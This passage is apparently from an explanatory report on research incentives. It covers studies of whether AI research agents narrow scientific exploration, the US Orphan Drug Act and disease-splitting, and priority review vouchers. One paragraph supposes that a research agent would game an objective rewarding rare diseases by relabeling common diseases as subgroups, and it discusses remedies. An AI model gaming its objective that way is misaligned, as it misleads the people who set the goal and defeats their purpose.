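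Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested ideas from five research-agent set-ups, ranging from a single prompt to a version of Co-Scientist. Each set-up started from five related papers, with instructions to produce novel ideas. The 219,655 ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research areas. They were also closer to the starting papers than later human papers citing those papers were.

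Tang and Yang then checked the ideas against the most common keywords in the following year's papers. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. Stronger models might do better, since four of the five language models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

### The argument that AI favors what people can measure

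In May 2026 Bisht and colleagues attributed this kind of narrowing to the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure, ignoring the rest, and eventually assuming the rest doesn't exist. Machine learning needs a number to optimize and usually a lot of data, so research that uses it tends to move toward problems that have both.

Bisht and colleagues add that current AI research is mostly "technology-push", in which people start with a capable tool and look for problems that suit it. The alternative, "demand-pull", starts with a need. They give the example of MatterGen, which can design materials with whatever property the user specifies. A scientist must still decide which property is holding batteries back.

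The argument is plausible, and it fits the behavior of Fujimura's agent, which used the same type of satellite data in four of its five studies. But the main evidence Bisht and colleagues cite for the drift is the study by Hao and colleagues, so their argument doesn't add independent support. In their own experiment, which concerns a related problem, they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and the answers converged. A scientist who consults several companies' models may therefore get less variety than expected.

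Some of the missing data exists but is unpublished. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses. The experiments the model selected did better than those that experienced chemists chose.

### The case that AI encourages novelty

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, found a more favorable result in about 1.1 million papers. They counted a paper as highly novel if it ranked in the top 10% of its field for citing combinations of journals that are rarely cited together. Papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be highly novel and 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused.

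This result is compatible with that of Hao and colleagues. A thousand papers could each combine geology with machine learning and look unusual beside ordinary geology, yet together cover a narrow range of topics. The measure also somewhat favors AI papers, because geologists who use AI have more reason than other geologists to cite machine-learning venues. Both teams found associations and can't say what caused them.

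Economic theory gives a reason why AI could make novel research more rewarding. In the model of Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, questions lie along a line and nearby questions have similar answers. If researchers know what a drug does at 10 mg and at 50 mg, they can make a fair guess about 30 mg. A scientist chooses how far beyond existing knowledge to aim, and a successful discovery at distance *d* is worth:

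- without AI: *d* − *d*²/(6*q*), for distances up to 3*q*
- with AI: *d*, if *d* is within the AI's range

The value *q* is how much uncertainty decision-makers will accept before they decline to act. The squared term is the loss from uncertainty about the questions between the old knowledge and the new discovery. AI removes this loss by answering those questions, but only when the gap is within its range.

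Suppose *q* is 1 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the scientist's best choice is to aim at a distance of 3, which is worth 3 − 9/6 = 1.5. The table shows what changes as the AI improves.

| AI's range | Best value without AI | Value at the edge of the AI's range | Distance the scientist chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

Weak AI makes no difference, moderate AI makes the scientist more cautious, and strong AI makes the scientist more ambitious. The cautious stage disappears if research is expensive enough. Gans doesn't consider the cautious stage harmful, because people make better decisions with the AI's help even though each discovery is less novel.

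The model applies only loosely to research agents. Its AI helps people use discoveries, while human scientists still pick the questions. It also rewards scientists for how useful their discoveries are, whereas real careers depend heavily on proxies such as citations. But it shows how AI could narrow research for a while and widen it later. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, mostly with older methods, might belong to the moderate stage.

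### Systems built to find overlooked ideas

Developers can also make the search for overlooked ideas part of the objective. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, adapted Sourati and Evans's approach to research on language models. They reduced 16,068 papers to 273 recurring ideas and trained two models. One estimates coherence, or how plausibly a set of ideas could belong in the same paper. The other estimates availability, or how close the set is to what existing groups of authors have worked on. They then scored all 3.35 million possible combinations of three ideas:

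score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Both terms are standardized. A higher β moves the search further from ideas the community would come up with on its own, and the team set it at 0.7. A language model turned the top 300 combinations into proposals.

These amounted to 225 distinct ideas by a standard measure of diversity. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a combination 300 separate times, it produced only 57 distinct ideas. It produced 198 when it generated all 300 in one session with its earlier suggestions in view. Much of the repetition therefore came from asking for each combination separately, which is easy to fix.

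Ten paid raters gave the system's ideas and Claude's the same average quality score, 4.03 out of 5. They saw only ten ideas per method. Random combinations averaged 3.75, slightly more than the ideas from Google's Gemini. Ratings this close can't show much about which method is best. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work, and that company sells research-discovery tools.

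The team also trained the models on papers from before 2025 and counted how many of the 10,000 highest-scoring combinations appeared in 2025 papers. With β at zero, the models found 762 of the 2,424 combinations in that year's papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of these were strictly new, meaning that the three ideas had never appeared together in an earlier paper. With β at 0.4, the total fell to 453 but the number of strictly new combinations rose to 40. With β at 0.9, there were no matches.

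This is good evidence that the coherence score measures something real. It can't confirm that the system finds valuable ideas that people would miss, because those wouldn't appear in the next year's papers. Artiles and colleagues accept that a proper test would take years. They also warn that a community may avoid an idea for ethical or safety reasons, and that the availability score doesn't separate such ideas from ones the community has overlooked. The score also has no term for importance, so the system could fill its list with ideas that people neglect for good reason.

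### Evidence that could settle the question

It is hard to tell whether AI narrows research by comparing papers that used it with papers that didn't, because the scientists who use AI differ from those who don't. A sudden change in what AI can do offers a better test. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein (2026) of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The study found that after AlphaFold2 was introduced, basic research on proteins that had lacked structural information increased relative to research on proteins that already had it.

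That result supports the optimistic view, but it also fits what Hao and colleagues found about data, because researchers still worked where data was available, and AI had produced data on proteins that previously had little. AI may narrow research when people use it to analyze existing datasets and widen it when it creates new ones. Releasing a large dataset in a neglected field would help test this. If AI research soon followed, missing data was probably the main obstacle. If it didn't, funding or career incentives would be more likely explanations.

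Researchers could also test directly whether AI displaces other work. If a university has too few licenses for a research agent, it could allocate them by lottery and track what every applicant studies over the next few years. The winners would drop topics with little data if the pessimistic view is right, and would keep those topics or move into new ones if the optimistic view is right. Gans's model also predicts that novelty within a single field will first fall and then rise as the tools improve, provided research in that field is cheap enough.

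The most useful test of the ranking systems would be to pay scientists to carry out ideas that score highly for citations, expert interest or unavailability, along with some chosen at random. The scientists shouldn't know which method produced which idea. The funder would then need to judge the results by something other than citations or interest, such as how much they improved a treatment, because using either of those measures would favour the method that selects for it.

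## The Orphan Drug Act: rewarding work on rare diseases

The US Orphan Drug Act steers research mainly by the number of people who have a disease, a simpler measure than predicted citations or expert interest. Congress passed it in 1983 to encourage companies to develop orphan drugs, which treat diseases so rare that sales might never repay the cost of development.

### How the law works

The shortage of drugs for rare diseases grew partly out of a 1962 safety reform, in which Congress began to require proof from clinical trials that a new drug works. Alonso Ruiz, Large and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, describe how the added cost of trials led companies to abandon drugs with small markets, including some that doctors already knew to be effective. A trial costs about as much for a rare disease as for a common one, but the drug has far fewer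 buyers. In the decade before 1983, US regulators approved just ten drugs for rare diseases, according to Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*.

Under the original law, a company had to show that it had "no reasonable expectation" of recovering its costs from American sales. This test limited the subsidy to drugs that companies would probably not develop without it, so it directly targeted counterfactual impact. But companies had to forecast sales of a drug that didn't exist yet and disclose their finances to the government, and few responded.

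In 1984 Congress added an easier way to qualify. A disease now needed only to affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, whatever the company expected to earn, so the number of patients became a proxy for unprofitability. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues report that officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed a limit of 100,000, and that legislators wanted a higher one to include Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. Bagley and colleagues point out that federal inspectors later called the 200,000 limit "an arbitrary ceiling".

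To get the benefits, a company applies to the FDA for an orphan designation, which requires evidence that the disease is rare and that the drug might help. A designation is therefore an early step, and most designated drugs never reach the market. The main benefits are:

- a tax credit on the cost of clinical trials, originally 50% and since 2017 only 25%
- seven years of market exclusivity after approval, which covers only the approved disease
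- a waiver of the FDA's application fee, which *Special FDA designations for drug development* puts at potentially more than $3 million.

The credit is a push incentive and the exclusivity is a pull incentive. Exclusivity adds little when a patent already keeps competitors out. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which exclusivity outlasted every patent for 50% of the orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, but only 18% of those approved between 2005 and 2014.

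A simplified example shows which projects a tax credit can affect. Suppose three drugs each need $100 million in trials, and a company develops a drug if it expects to earn more than it spends.

| Expected earnings before trial costs | No credit (trials cost $100 million) | 25% credit ($75 million) | 50% credit ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | No | No | No |
| $60 million | No | No | Yes |
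| $150 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 50% credit changes whether a drug is developed only in the middle row. The least profitable drug still isn't worth developing, and the owner of the most profitable one receives a $50 million subsidy for trials that would have happened anyway. The law doesn't distinguish between these cases, since all three diseases might have fewer than 200,000 patients.

### Yin's comparison of rare and less rare diseases

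Drug approvals rose quickly after 1983, but biotechnology was also advancing, so a simple count would overstate the law's effect. In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, Yin (2006) used difference-in-differences, comparing the growth in research on rare diseases after the law with the growth for similar diseases that didn't qualify. This removes the effect of anything that helped both groups equally.

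Yin started from a patient organization's list of 1,177 uncommon diseases. The list dates from shortly after the law passed and has hardly changed since, so companies could not have influenced it by inventing new disease categories. Of the diseases on it, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 patients throughout the study and 148 stayed above. Yin then searched industry journals for every new clinical trial on these diseases from 1981 to 1994.

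Before the 1984 change, companies started an average of 11 trials a year for the rare diseases and 19 for the less rare ones. Over the next eleven years the averages were 72 and 70. Trials therefore rose 6.4-fold in the first group and 3.6-fold in the second, and dividing one by the other gives an extra increase of about 76%. Yin's main estimate comes from a regression that also allows for differences between individual years:

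log(expected new trials) = disease effect + year effect + *b* × (1 if the disease is rare and the year is 1984 or later, otherwise 0)

The estimate of *b* was 0.52. Since e^0.52 is about 1.68, the law appears to have increased new trials for long-recognized rare diseases by 68%. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues report that Yin's published paper gives 69%.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. Yin had only three years of earlier data to check this, during which trials for rare diseases rose from 7 to 16 and trials for the others from 15 to 24, so the rare diseases may already have been catching up. Matheny and Herring (2013), in *Determinants of Pharmaceutical Availability*, add that common diseases may be harder to treat, because diseases that are easy to cure tend not to stay common.

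A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Six diseases, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, passed 200,000 patients during the study and stopped qualifying at different times. New trials for them then fell by about 30% relative to trials for similar diseases. Six diseases is a small sample, but we would expect such a fall if the incentives mattered.

### The rarest diseases gained least

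In the three years after the 1984 change, new trials for rare diseases were 182% higher than expected from the comparison group, but the effect later fell by more than half. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials roughly doubled and then mostly fell back. Yin's explanation is that companies already had drugs that were not worth testing without a subsidy, and once they had tested those, the credit wasn't large enough to make them look for new ones.

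For diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, the increase was larger and lasted. Yin's estimate for this group corresponds to a rise of 183% over the whole period. (The working paper prints 83%, but its own formula gives 183%.) But only nine of the 1,023 rare diseases had that many patients, and a statistical test did not rule out that both groups followed the same pattern.

In the published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) again found a sustained rise among the more common rare diseases and only a one-time addition to the stock of drugs for the rest. Yin explains that a tax credit lowers costs but doesn't change revenue, so it does little for diseases where revenue is very small. These low-revenue diseases correspond to the top row of the table above. In the 2006 data, 797 of the 1,023 rare diseases had no new trial in the eleven years after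 1984.

Matheny and Herring examined prescriptions recorded in surveys of visits to American doctors in 1985, 1996 and 2006. If the law helps patients, doctors should write noticeably more prescriptions for diseases with slightly fewer than 200,000 patients than for diseases with slightly more. They found no significant jump at the threshold. One explanation they offer is that exclusivity let companies raise the prices of existing drugs, which reduced prescriptions enough to cancel out the gain from new drugs.

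This result is weaker evidence against the law than it first appears. Few diseases lie close to the threshold, and estimates of how many people have them are often rough. If companies can also bring a disease with 250,000 patients under the threshold by redefining it, the law would affect diseases on both sides of it and there would be no jump at that point. The test also can't detect benefits to patients with much rarer diseases.

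Other studies that Matheny and Herring review suggest a modest benefit. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel estimated in 2003 that the law raised the chance of a patient receiving any drug for a disease from 5% to 6%. Grabowski found in 2005 that more than half of the drugs approved for rare diseases between 1983 and 2002 already had approval for another use. Some of the rare-disease approvals would have changed little for patients, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for diseases its approval doesn't cover.

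### Splitting common diseases into rare ones

Off-label prescribing also gives companies a way around the threshold. Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained an orphan designation for Spheramine, a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's is not rare, but its late stages affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. If Titan had expected the drug to help Parkinson's patients at other stages too, it could have tested the drug on late-stage patients, collected the tax credit, and relied on doctors to prescribe it to the rest. Yin doesn't know whether Titan intended this, and offers the case only as an illustration.

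By June 2003 the FDA had designated 1,228 orphan drugs. About 40% were for subdivisions of the diseases on Yin's list, including 286 for parts of diseases that were not themselves rare. A subdivision can reflect real biology, so Yin worked out how companies would behave if they were splitting diseases to get the subsidy, a practice the working paper calls balkanization.

A company gains most from splitting a disease that is slightly too common to qualify, and nothing from splitting one that already qualifies. Splitting a very common disease costs too much, because companies may not advertise off-label uses and so could not market the drug to millions of people. Splitting should therefore be most common for diseases with just over 200,000 patients, and drugs for split diseases should sell more than expected from their official patient numbers.

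Yin's evidence mostly fits this pattern:

- After the six growing diseases stopped qualifying, trials for rare subdivisions of them rose by 285%, while trials for the whole diseases fell.
- After the law, trials for rare subdivisions of diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients rose 462% more than trials for subdivisions of larger diseases.
- Doctors prescribed drugs approved for part of a common disease 319% more often than drugs for traditional rare diseases with the same number of eligible patients.
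- Drugs for parts of common diseases were 32% less likely to contain a new active substance and 24% less likely to receive the faster review that the FDA gives to major improvements.

The increase in trials after diseases outgrew the limit is the most persuasive of these results, because little about the diseases had changed except their legal status. The prescription evidence is rougher, because the survey recorded no prescriptions for 142 of the 240 drugs and couldn't reliably separate off-label from approved use. Yin also compared splitting in common and rare diseases directly and found no statistically significant difference.

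Yin estimated that balkanization accounts for about 25% of the trials that the law generated. About 10% were trials that companies would have run anyway and had merely relabeled, and the other 15% were extra trials of drugs whose real markets were too large to deserve the subsidy. Only the relabeled trials were pure waste. The extra trials would not have happened without the law, and someone who cares more about health than rarity might welcome them.

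The 25% estimate comes from the 2006 working paper. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues cite Yin's later published paper on splitting only for the finding that 10% of the trials would have taken place without the law, so 10% is the safer number to quote. Both estimates are based on trials that began before 1995, so they don't measure how common splitting is today.

### When a subdivision is real

Splitting a disease sometimes improves treatment, because patients with the same diagnosis can have different underlying diseases, and a drug that works for one group may do nothing for another. Yin found signs of this in the timing of trials. Trials for parts of common diseases increased as soon as the law offered a reward, but trials for parts of already rare diseases, where splitting brought no extra subsidy, took off only around 1990. Yin attributes the delay to the time needed to identify real subtypes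 and develop drugs for them. Extending the estimates to the 240 orphan drugs then on the market, Yin attributed about 60 to balkanization and another 60 to better targeting.

Genetic tests and other biological markers have since made subdivisions more common. Bagley and colleagues report that 16% of orphan approvals from 2009 to 2015 were for groups defined by such markers. Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017), in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, found that designations for these groups had risen along with total orphan designations. Herder (2017) connects the trend to a long-standing worry about "salami slicing" in a commentary on their study, *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?*

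A subdivision of a disease based on a marker is more believable if the drug doesn't work in patients without the marker. Since 2013 the FDA has required companies to state whether the disease they are targeting is part of a larger one, but Alonso Ruiz and colleagues found no evaluation of whether this helped. Prescriptions could provide a later check. If most of a drug's users are outside the group the company named, that group was probably too narrow.

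Even when a subdivision of a disease is real, a drug for it may not need a subsidy. Ivacaftor treats cystic fibrosis, already a rare disease, in the 4% to 5% of patients who have a particular mutation, yet it earned its manufacturer $700 million in 2016. According to Bagley and colleagues, the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in 2015, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. In one large insurer's records, orphan drugs rose from 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016.

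At those prices, more drugs belong in the bottom row of the table, where the company would go ahead without help. Bagley and colleagues accept that fewer orphan drugs would exist without the law, but argue that the law matters less than it used to. Unlike a fixed number of patients, the 1983 unprofitability test could have adjusted to rising prices, because it was based on costs and sales at the time of the application.

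### Forty years of designations

In *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, Fermaglich and Miller (2023), two researchers in the FDA's orphan drug office, counted all the program's designations and approvals from 1983 to 2022. They found 6,340 designations for 1,079 diseases. Of these designations, 882 led to at least one approval, covering 392 diseases. Cancer accounted for 38% of both designations and approvals.

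Half of the designations went to just 68 diseases, while 442 diseases had only one each. The table shows five of the diseases that companies pursued most.

| Disease | Designations | Designations that led to an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 185 | 4 |
| Acute myeloid leukemia | 183 | 14 |
| Multiple myeloma | 130 | 19 |
| HIV | 92 | 23 |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 78 | 0 |

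Companies also worked on diseases that were hard to treat, such as pancreatic cancer and glioblastoma. Cancer attracted them partly because governments had paid for decades of basic research that identified specific molecules to target, and partly because investors expected good returns. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues cite a study in which companies' share prices rose by an average of 3.36% after an orphan designation, and by more when the drug was for cancer.

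Whether the law has succeeded depends partly on how success is measured. Before 1983 the FDA approved about two drugs a year for rare diseases. In 2022 such drugs made up 49% of the new drugs it approved. Cystic fibrosis and HIV, which once killed most patients young, are now manageable for many people, partly because of drugs with orphan status. Bagley and colleagues note that half of the orphan drugs approved in the United States have been the first of their kind, a much higher share than among other drugs.

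Yet only about 5% of rare diseases have an approved drug. Researchers estimate that there are between 7,000 and 10,000 rare diseases, so the 392 with an approved drug make up between 4% and 6%. This measure is too harsh on the law in one way, because it gives a disease with 20 patients the same weight as one with 150,000. The share of patients with a treatment could be much higher, a question Fermaglich and Miller leave to future research. An approved drug may also bring only slight relief, in which case the 5% is too generous.

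The law also subsidizes only the clinical trials that a neglected disease needs, not the earlier research. A credit for trials is no use until somebody understands the disease well enough to have a drug to test, so for many rare diseases, grants for basic research may matter more than any reward for companies. Still, when a disease had only one designation, that designation led to an approval nearly 10% of the time, compared with 14% for all designations. Companies presumably chose the most promising of these diseases, but the small gap suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain why so few have worked on them.

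### The 2025 exemption from Medicare price negotiation

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 made orphan status more valuable, separately from the 1983 incentives. It required Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older Americans, to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs, but exempted any drug with a designation for just one rare disease. A company that pursued a second rare disease with the same drug could lose the exemption.

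In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption from Medicare price negotiation to drugs for any number of rare diseases. Medicare must wait 7 years before negotiating the price of a conventional drug and 11 years for a biologic (a drug made from living cells). Congress also changed when that wait begins, so that it now starts only when the FDA approves the drug for a disease that isn't rare. Jones Day's *Congress Expands Orphan Drug Exemptions From Medicare Price Negotiations* (2025) describes the aim as encouraging new treatments for rare diseases. The change affects negotiated prices from 2028 onward.

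The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first estimated that this would cost Medicare $4.9 billion over ten years. In October 2025 it raised the estimate to $8.8 billion, because the first had not fully counted several top-selling cancer drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B* reports a range of $6.7 billion to $10.9 billion, depending on how Medicare treats different formulations of the same drug.

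One of those cancer drugs was Merck's Keytruda, on which Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion in 2023. KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) explains that the FDA first approved Keytruda in September 2014, as an orphan drug for melanoma, and approved it for a common lung cancer 13 months later. Those 13 months no longer count toward the waiting period, so Medicare must wait a year longer to negotiate the price. Bristol Myers Squibb's Opdivo gets a similar delay. Johnson & Johnson's Darzalex, which is approved only for rare diseases, is now exempt from negotiation unless it gains approval for a disease that isn't rare.

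Supporters of the change reasonably argue that a drug for one rare disease sometimes works for another, and that the 2022 rule could penalize a company for finding out. BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) describes the change as a fix for that unintended disincentive, and the gains to Merck, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson as an unintended windfall. The pharmaceutical industry and the Trump administration have said that the broader exemption is needed to sustain investment in rare diseases.

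The argument applies to future research, but much of the money goes to drugs that companies developed long ago. Merck made its decisions about melanoma before 2014, so nothing Congress did in 2025 could affect them. For new drugs, the rule may encourage companies to study more rare diseases. It may also encourage them to start with a rare disease and delay seeking approval for a common one, since that approval starts the clock.

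Companies already had reason to collect designations, because each approved use brings its own seven years of exclusivity. According to Alonso Ruiz and colleagues, a quarter of approved orphan drugs had two or more designations. Keytruda and Opdivo each had more than ten. The added periods extended total exclusivity by 4.7 years for drugs with two designations and by 13.4 years for drugs with five. KFF warns that the exemption could cost more if companies respond by adding uses.

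Data on second designations could help settle the dispute. If the 2022 rule discouraged research, companies should have sought fewer second designations after it passed and more after July 2025, with little change in first designations. A recovery in applications wouldn't be enough evidence on its own, because applying takes little work. New trials in diseases that no company had studied before would be more useful evidence.

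### Other ways to draw the line

Several proposals and foreign laws try to adjust the rewards after a drug has qualified as an orphan drug. In 1990 Congress voted to withdraw exclusivity if a disease grew past 200,000 patients, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill. Yin suggested a fee for orphan drugs whose off-label sales exceed a set level, though this could also discourage companies from looking for other valuable uses. Japan collects a 1% sales tax on highly profitable orphan drugs until the company has repaid its subsidies. It also requires that an orphan drug meet a medical need, in addition to treating a rare disease.

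These measures recover money from companies whose drugs prove profitable, but they don't direct anyone toward the diseases that companies ignore. With a single threshold, a disease with 190,000 patients counts as much as one with 200, so companies have an incentive to pick the most profitable disease that qualifies. If no suitable disease qualifies, they can try to redefine one so that it does.

A research agent would have the same incentive if its objective favored diseases with fewer than 200,000 patients. It could qualify by adding "late-stage" or "in adults over 70" to the name of a common disease, and it would probably favor rare cancers, because there is plenty of data on them. Yin measured the law's effect on a list of diseases that companies couldn't change. As a partial remedy, the objective could likewise use a fixed list compiled before the agent starts work. The agent could still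 propose a subdivision, but it would have to count everyone with the disease unless it had evidence that the treatment fails in the other patients. That would prevent most relabeling. To reach the 95% of rare diseases without a drug, the objective would also need to give extra weight to diseases that nobody is working on.

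## Priority review vouchers: a prize for approved treatments

Unlike the Orphan Drug Act's tax credit, a priority review voucher is a pull incentive. A company receives one only after the FDA approves its treatment for an eligible disease. Congress created the first voucher program, for tropical diseases, in 2007 and added one for rare childhood diseases in 2012.

### How a voucher works

*Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) explains that each voucher involves two drugs, one that wins it and one that uses it.

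1. A company gets FDA approval for a drug or vaccine against a disease on the program's list.
2. The FDA gives the company a voucher.
3. The company keeps the voucher or sells it, and the buyer can sell it again.
4. The final holder submits it with an application for another product, which can be for any disease. The FDA then aims to finish its review in six months instead of ten.

Four extra months on the market can be worth a lot. Gilead paid $290 million for a voucher and used it for Biktarvy, an HIV drug that brought in $10.4 billion in 2022. At that rate, four months of sales come to about $3.5 billion before costs. Few drugs sell so well, though, and a faster review can still end in rejection, as it did when Novartis used the first voucher on a drug that the FDA turned down.

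The price has varied widely. Vouchers sold for as little as $67.5 million in 2014 and as much as $350 million the following year, then settled at around $100 million. In 2026 the price was about twice that. Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* covers a sale in April, and trend.at's *BioNTech investiert 205 Mio. Dollar für PRV* (2026) reports that BioNTech agreed in November to pay $205 million. (These vouchers are separate from the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot program that the FDA has quietly shelved, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.)

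Congress doesn't have to fund the prize, which probably helps explain why legislators like it. The voucher's buyer pays the seller and expects to recover the money from earlier sales of the second drug. Patients and insurers therefore bear much of the cost, although those patients also get the drug sooner.

Vouchers also make the FDA's work harder to plan. The agency charges a fee for each voucher review, which ranged from $2.32 million to $5.28 million in the program's earlier years, but it can't easily predict when a voucher will arrive or hire reviewers at short notice. CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites a 2016 government audit in which FDA officials said that reviews for pediatric vouchers interfered with their "ability to set priorities on the basis of public health needs". A drug that patients need more urgently could wait while reviewers work on one whose maker bought a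 voucher.

### Did the tropical program lead to more research?

In *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*, Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022) looked for an effect in 13,803 mid- and late-stage clinical trials that began between 2005 and 2019. They used a triple-difference design, which adds a second comparison to the kind of design Yin used for orphan drugs.

The first comparison was between eligible tropical diseases and four diseases with large markets in rich countries: heart disease, stroke, diabetes and lung cancer. The second was between trial registries. A product can win a voucher only if its developers registered the relevant trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, so the program should have had less effect on trials in other registries. In simplified form, the calculation is:

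effect = (growth for eligible diseases ÷ growth for other diseases, in the American registry) ÷ (the same ratio in other registries)

Suppose trials for eligible diseases doubled in the American registry while trials for the other diseases grew 1.6-fold, a ratio of 1.25. If the ratio was 1.2 in the other registries, the estimated effect is 1.25 ÷ 1.2, or an increase of about 4%. The other registries show how much tropical research would have grown anyway, for example because charities were spending more on it.

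Aerts and colleagues found a positive effect that was not statistically significant. If the program had made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 31% of the time. They also found no delayed effect, allowing for lags of up to ten years. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, especially since the data cover less than three years before the program began. If companies attracted by the voucher also ran more trials that they registered elsewhere, the method would subtract part of the real effect.

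Three FDA researchers, Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), reported a more favorable result in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*. They counted new drug development programs, including those that had not yet reached human trials, and compared them with programs for other infectious diseases. Developers had started 523 programs for eligible diseases since 2007, and 66% of these were for malaria or tuberculosis.

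The paper's summary reports significant new development for malaria and tuberculosis but not for other diseases. But its regression shows a statistically significant increase for the less common diseases and only a marginal one for malaria and tuberculosis. The discrepancy is partly between absolute and proportional growth. For diseases with at least 10 million cases a year, new programs rose from an average of 21 a year to 53. For rarer diseases they rose from 2 to 12, a much larger percentage increase but only ten more programs a year.

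A third study, by Jain and colleagues in 2017, found a relative decline. *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an evidence review for the funder Open Philanthropy, includes it. The three studies measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerts and colleagues | Mid- and late-stage trials | Four common chronic diseases, and other registries | No significant effect |
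| Kerr and colleagues | All new development programs, including laboratory work | Other infectious diseases | Increase, clearest for less common diseases |
| Jain and colleagues | Products entering first human trials | All products entering first human trials | 32 products before and 34 after, but a fall in share from 1.9% to 1.5% |

Starting a laboratory program is much cheaper than running a late-stage trial, and developers can easily drop such a program. Of the 523 programs that Kerr and colleagues counted, 85% had failed or were still in preclinical development. Even a real increase in early work could therefore add few late-stage trials.

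Other infectious diseases are a closer scientific comparison for malaria than heart disease is, but comparing them with tropical diseases can't separate the voucher's effect from that of other support for tropical research. Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the Gates Foundation provided about 5% of research spending on 13 eligible products between 2007 and 2021, and think this could explain some of the growth. They conclude that a large, consistent effect is unlikely but a small one is possible, which seems a fair reading of all three studies.

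### A voucher for a drug already in use

Miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, shows how a company could win a voucher without developing a new drug. Researchers first studied it as a cancer treatment in the 1980s. In 1995 a World Health Organization (WHO) research program and the company Asta Medica began developing it for leishmaniasis, and India approved it in 2002.

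Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026) report in *Priority without progress* that Paladin Labs bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008 and that Knight Therapeutics later took it over. Knight collected data from existing studies and submitted them to the FDA, which approved the drug in March 2014. Knight then sold the resulting voucher to Gilead for $125 million, almost 15 times what Paladin had paid for the drug.

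This was possible because the law counted a drug as new if the FDA had never approved its active ingredient, even if doctors in India or Brazil had used it for decades. When the FDA added Chagas disease to the list in 2015, developers raced to register benznidazole, a Chagas drug that had been on sale since 1971.

Congress tightened the rules in 2017. According to the FDA's *Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*, the company must now submit at least one new clinical study that it ran or sponsored and that was essential to the approval. The rule excludes applications based entirely on other people's research but doesn't require a new drug. Nifurtimox, another Chagas drug from the 1970s, won a voucher in 2020 after the FDA approved it for children. Gosnell and colleagues think such cases will become rare, mainly because few old drugs could still qualify.

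Goh and colleagues reviewed all 14 products that won tropical disease vouchers from 2007 to 2024. Five had been used in affected countries for more than a decade before FDA approval. The review puts the median gap between a product's first use or approval in an affected country and its FDA approval at roughly nine years (it gives both 8.7 and 9.7). That median can't cover all 14 products, because seven had no clear record of earlier use in an affected country. Some of those seven weren't entirely new either. For example, moxidectin, which treats river blindness, had been a veterinary drug since the 1990s.

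The review shows that much of what the prize rewarded was paperwork for old drugs. It can't show whether the voucher increased research overall, because it covers only winners and has no comparison group.

Bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug, and moxidectin are better cases. An unnamed source at Janssen said that after mid-stage trials of bedaquiline, the company faced internal pressure to fund something more profitable, and supporters used the expected value of a voucher to defend the project. Gosnell and colleagues take this account from a 2021 article co-written by Ridley, who helped invent the voucher, so it is suggestive but not independent evidence. The evidence for moxidectin is stronger, because its nonprofit developer raised $13 million from an investment fund on the prospect of a voucher.

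### Did the winning products reach patients?

Access was mixed by the measures Goh and colleagues used. Eight of the 14 products passed the WHO quality check that most major international health buyers require, and eight were on the WHO's list of essential medicines. But those listings came a median of 5.2 years before FDA approval, so the voucher can't have caused most of them.

Gosnell and colleagues estimated the number of treatment courses that developers supplied each year per 1,000 cases of the relevant disease. They had enough data to do this for seven products and had only moderate confidence in the results.

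| Product | Disease | FDA approval | In use abroad for at least ten years before? | Courses per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nifurtimox | Chagas disease | 2020 | Yes | 260 |
| Bedaquiline | Tuberculosis | 2012 | No | 150 |
| Artemether/lumefantrine | Malaria | 2009 | Yes | 136 |
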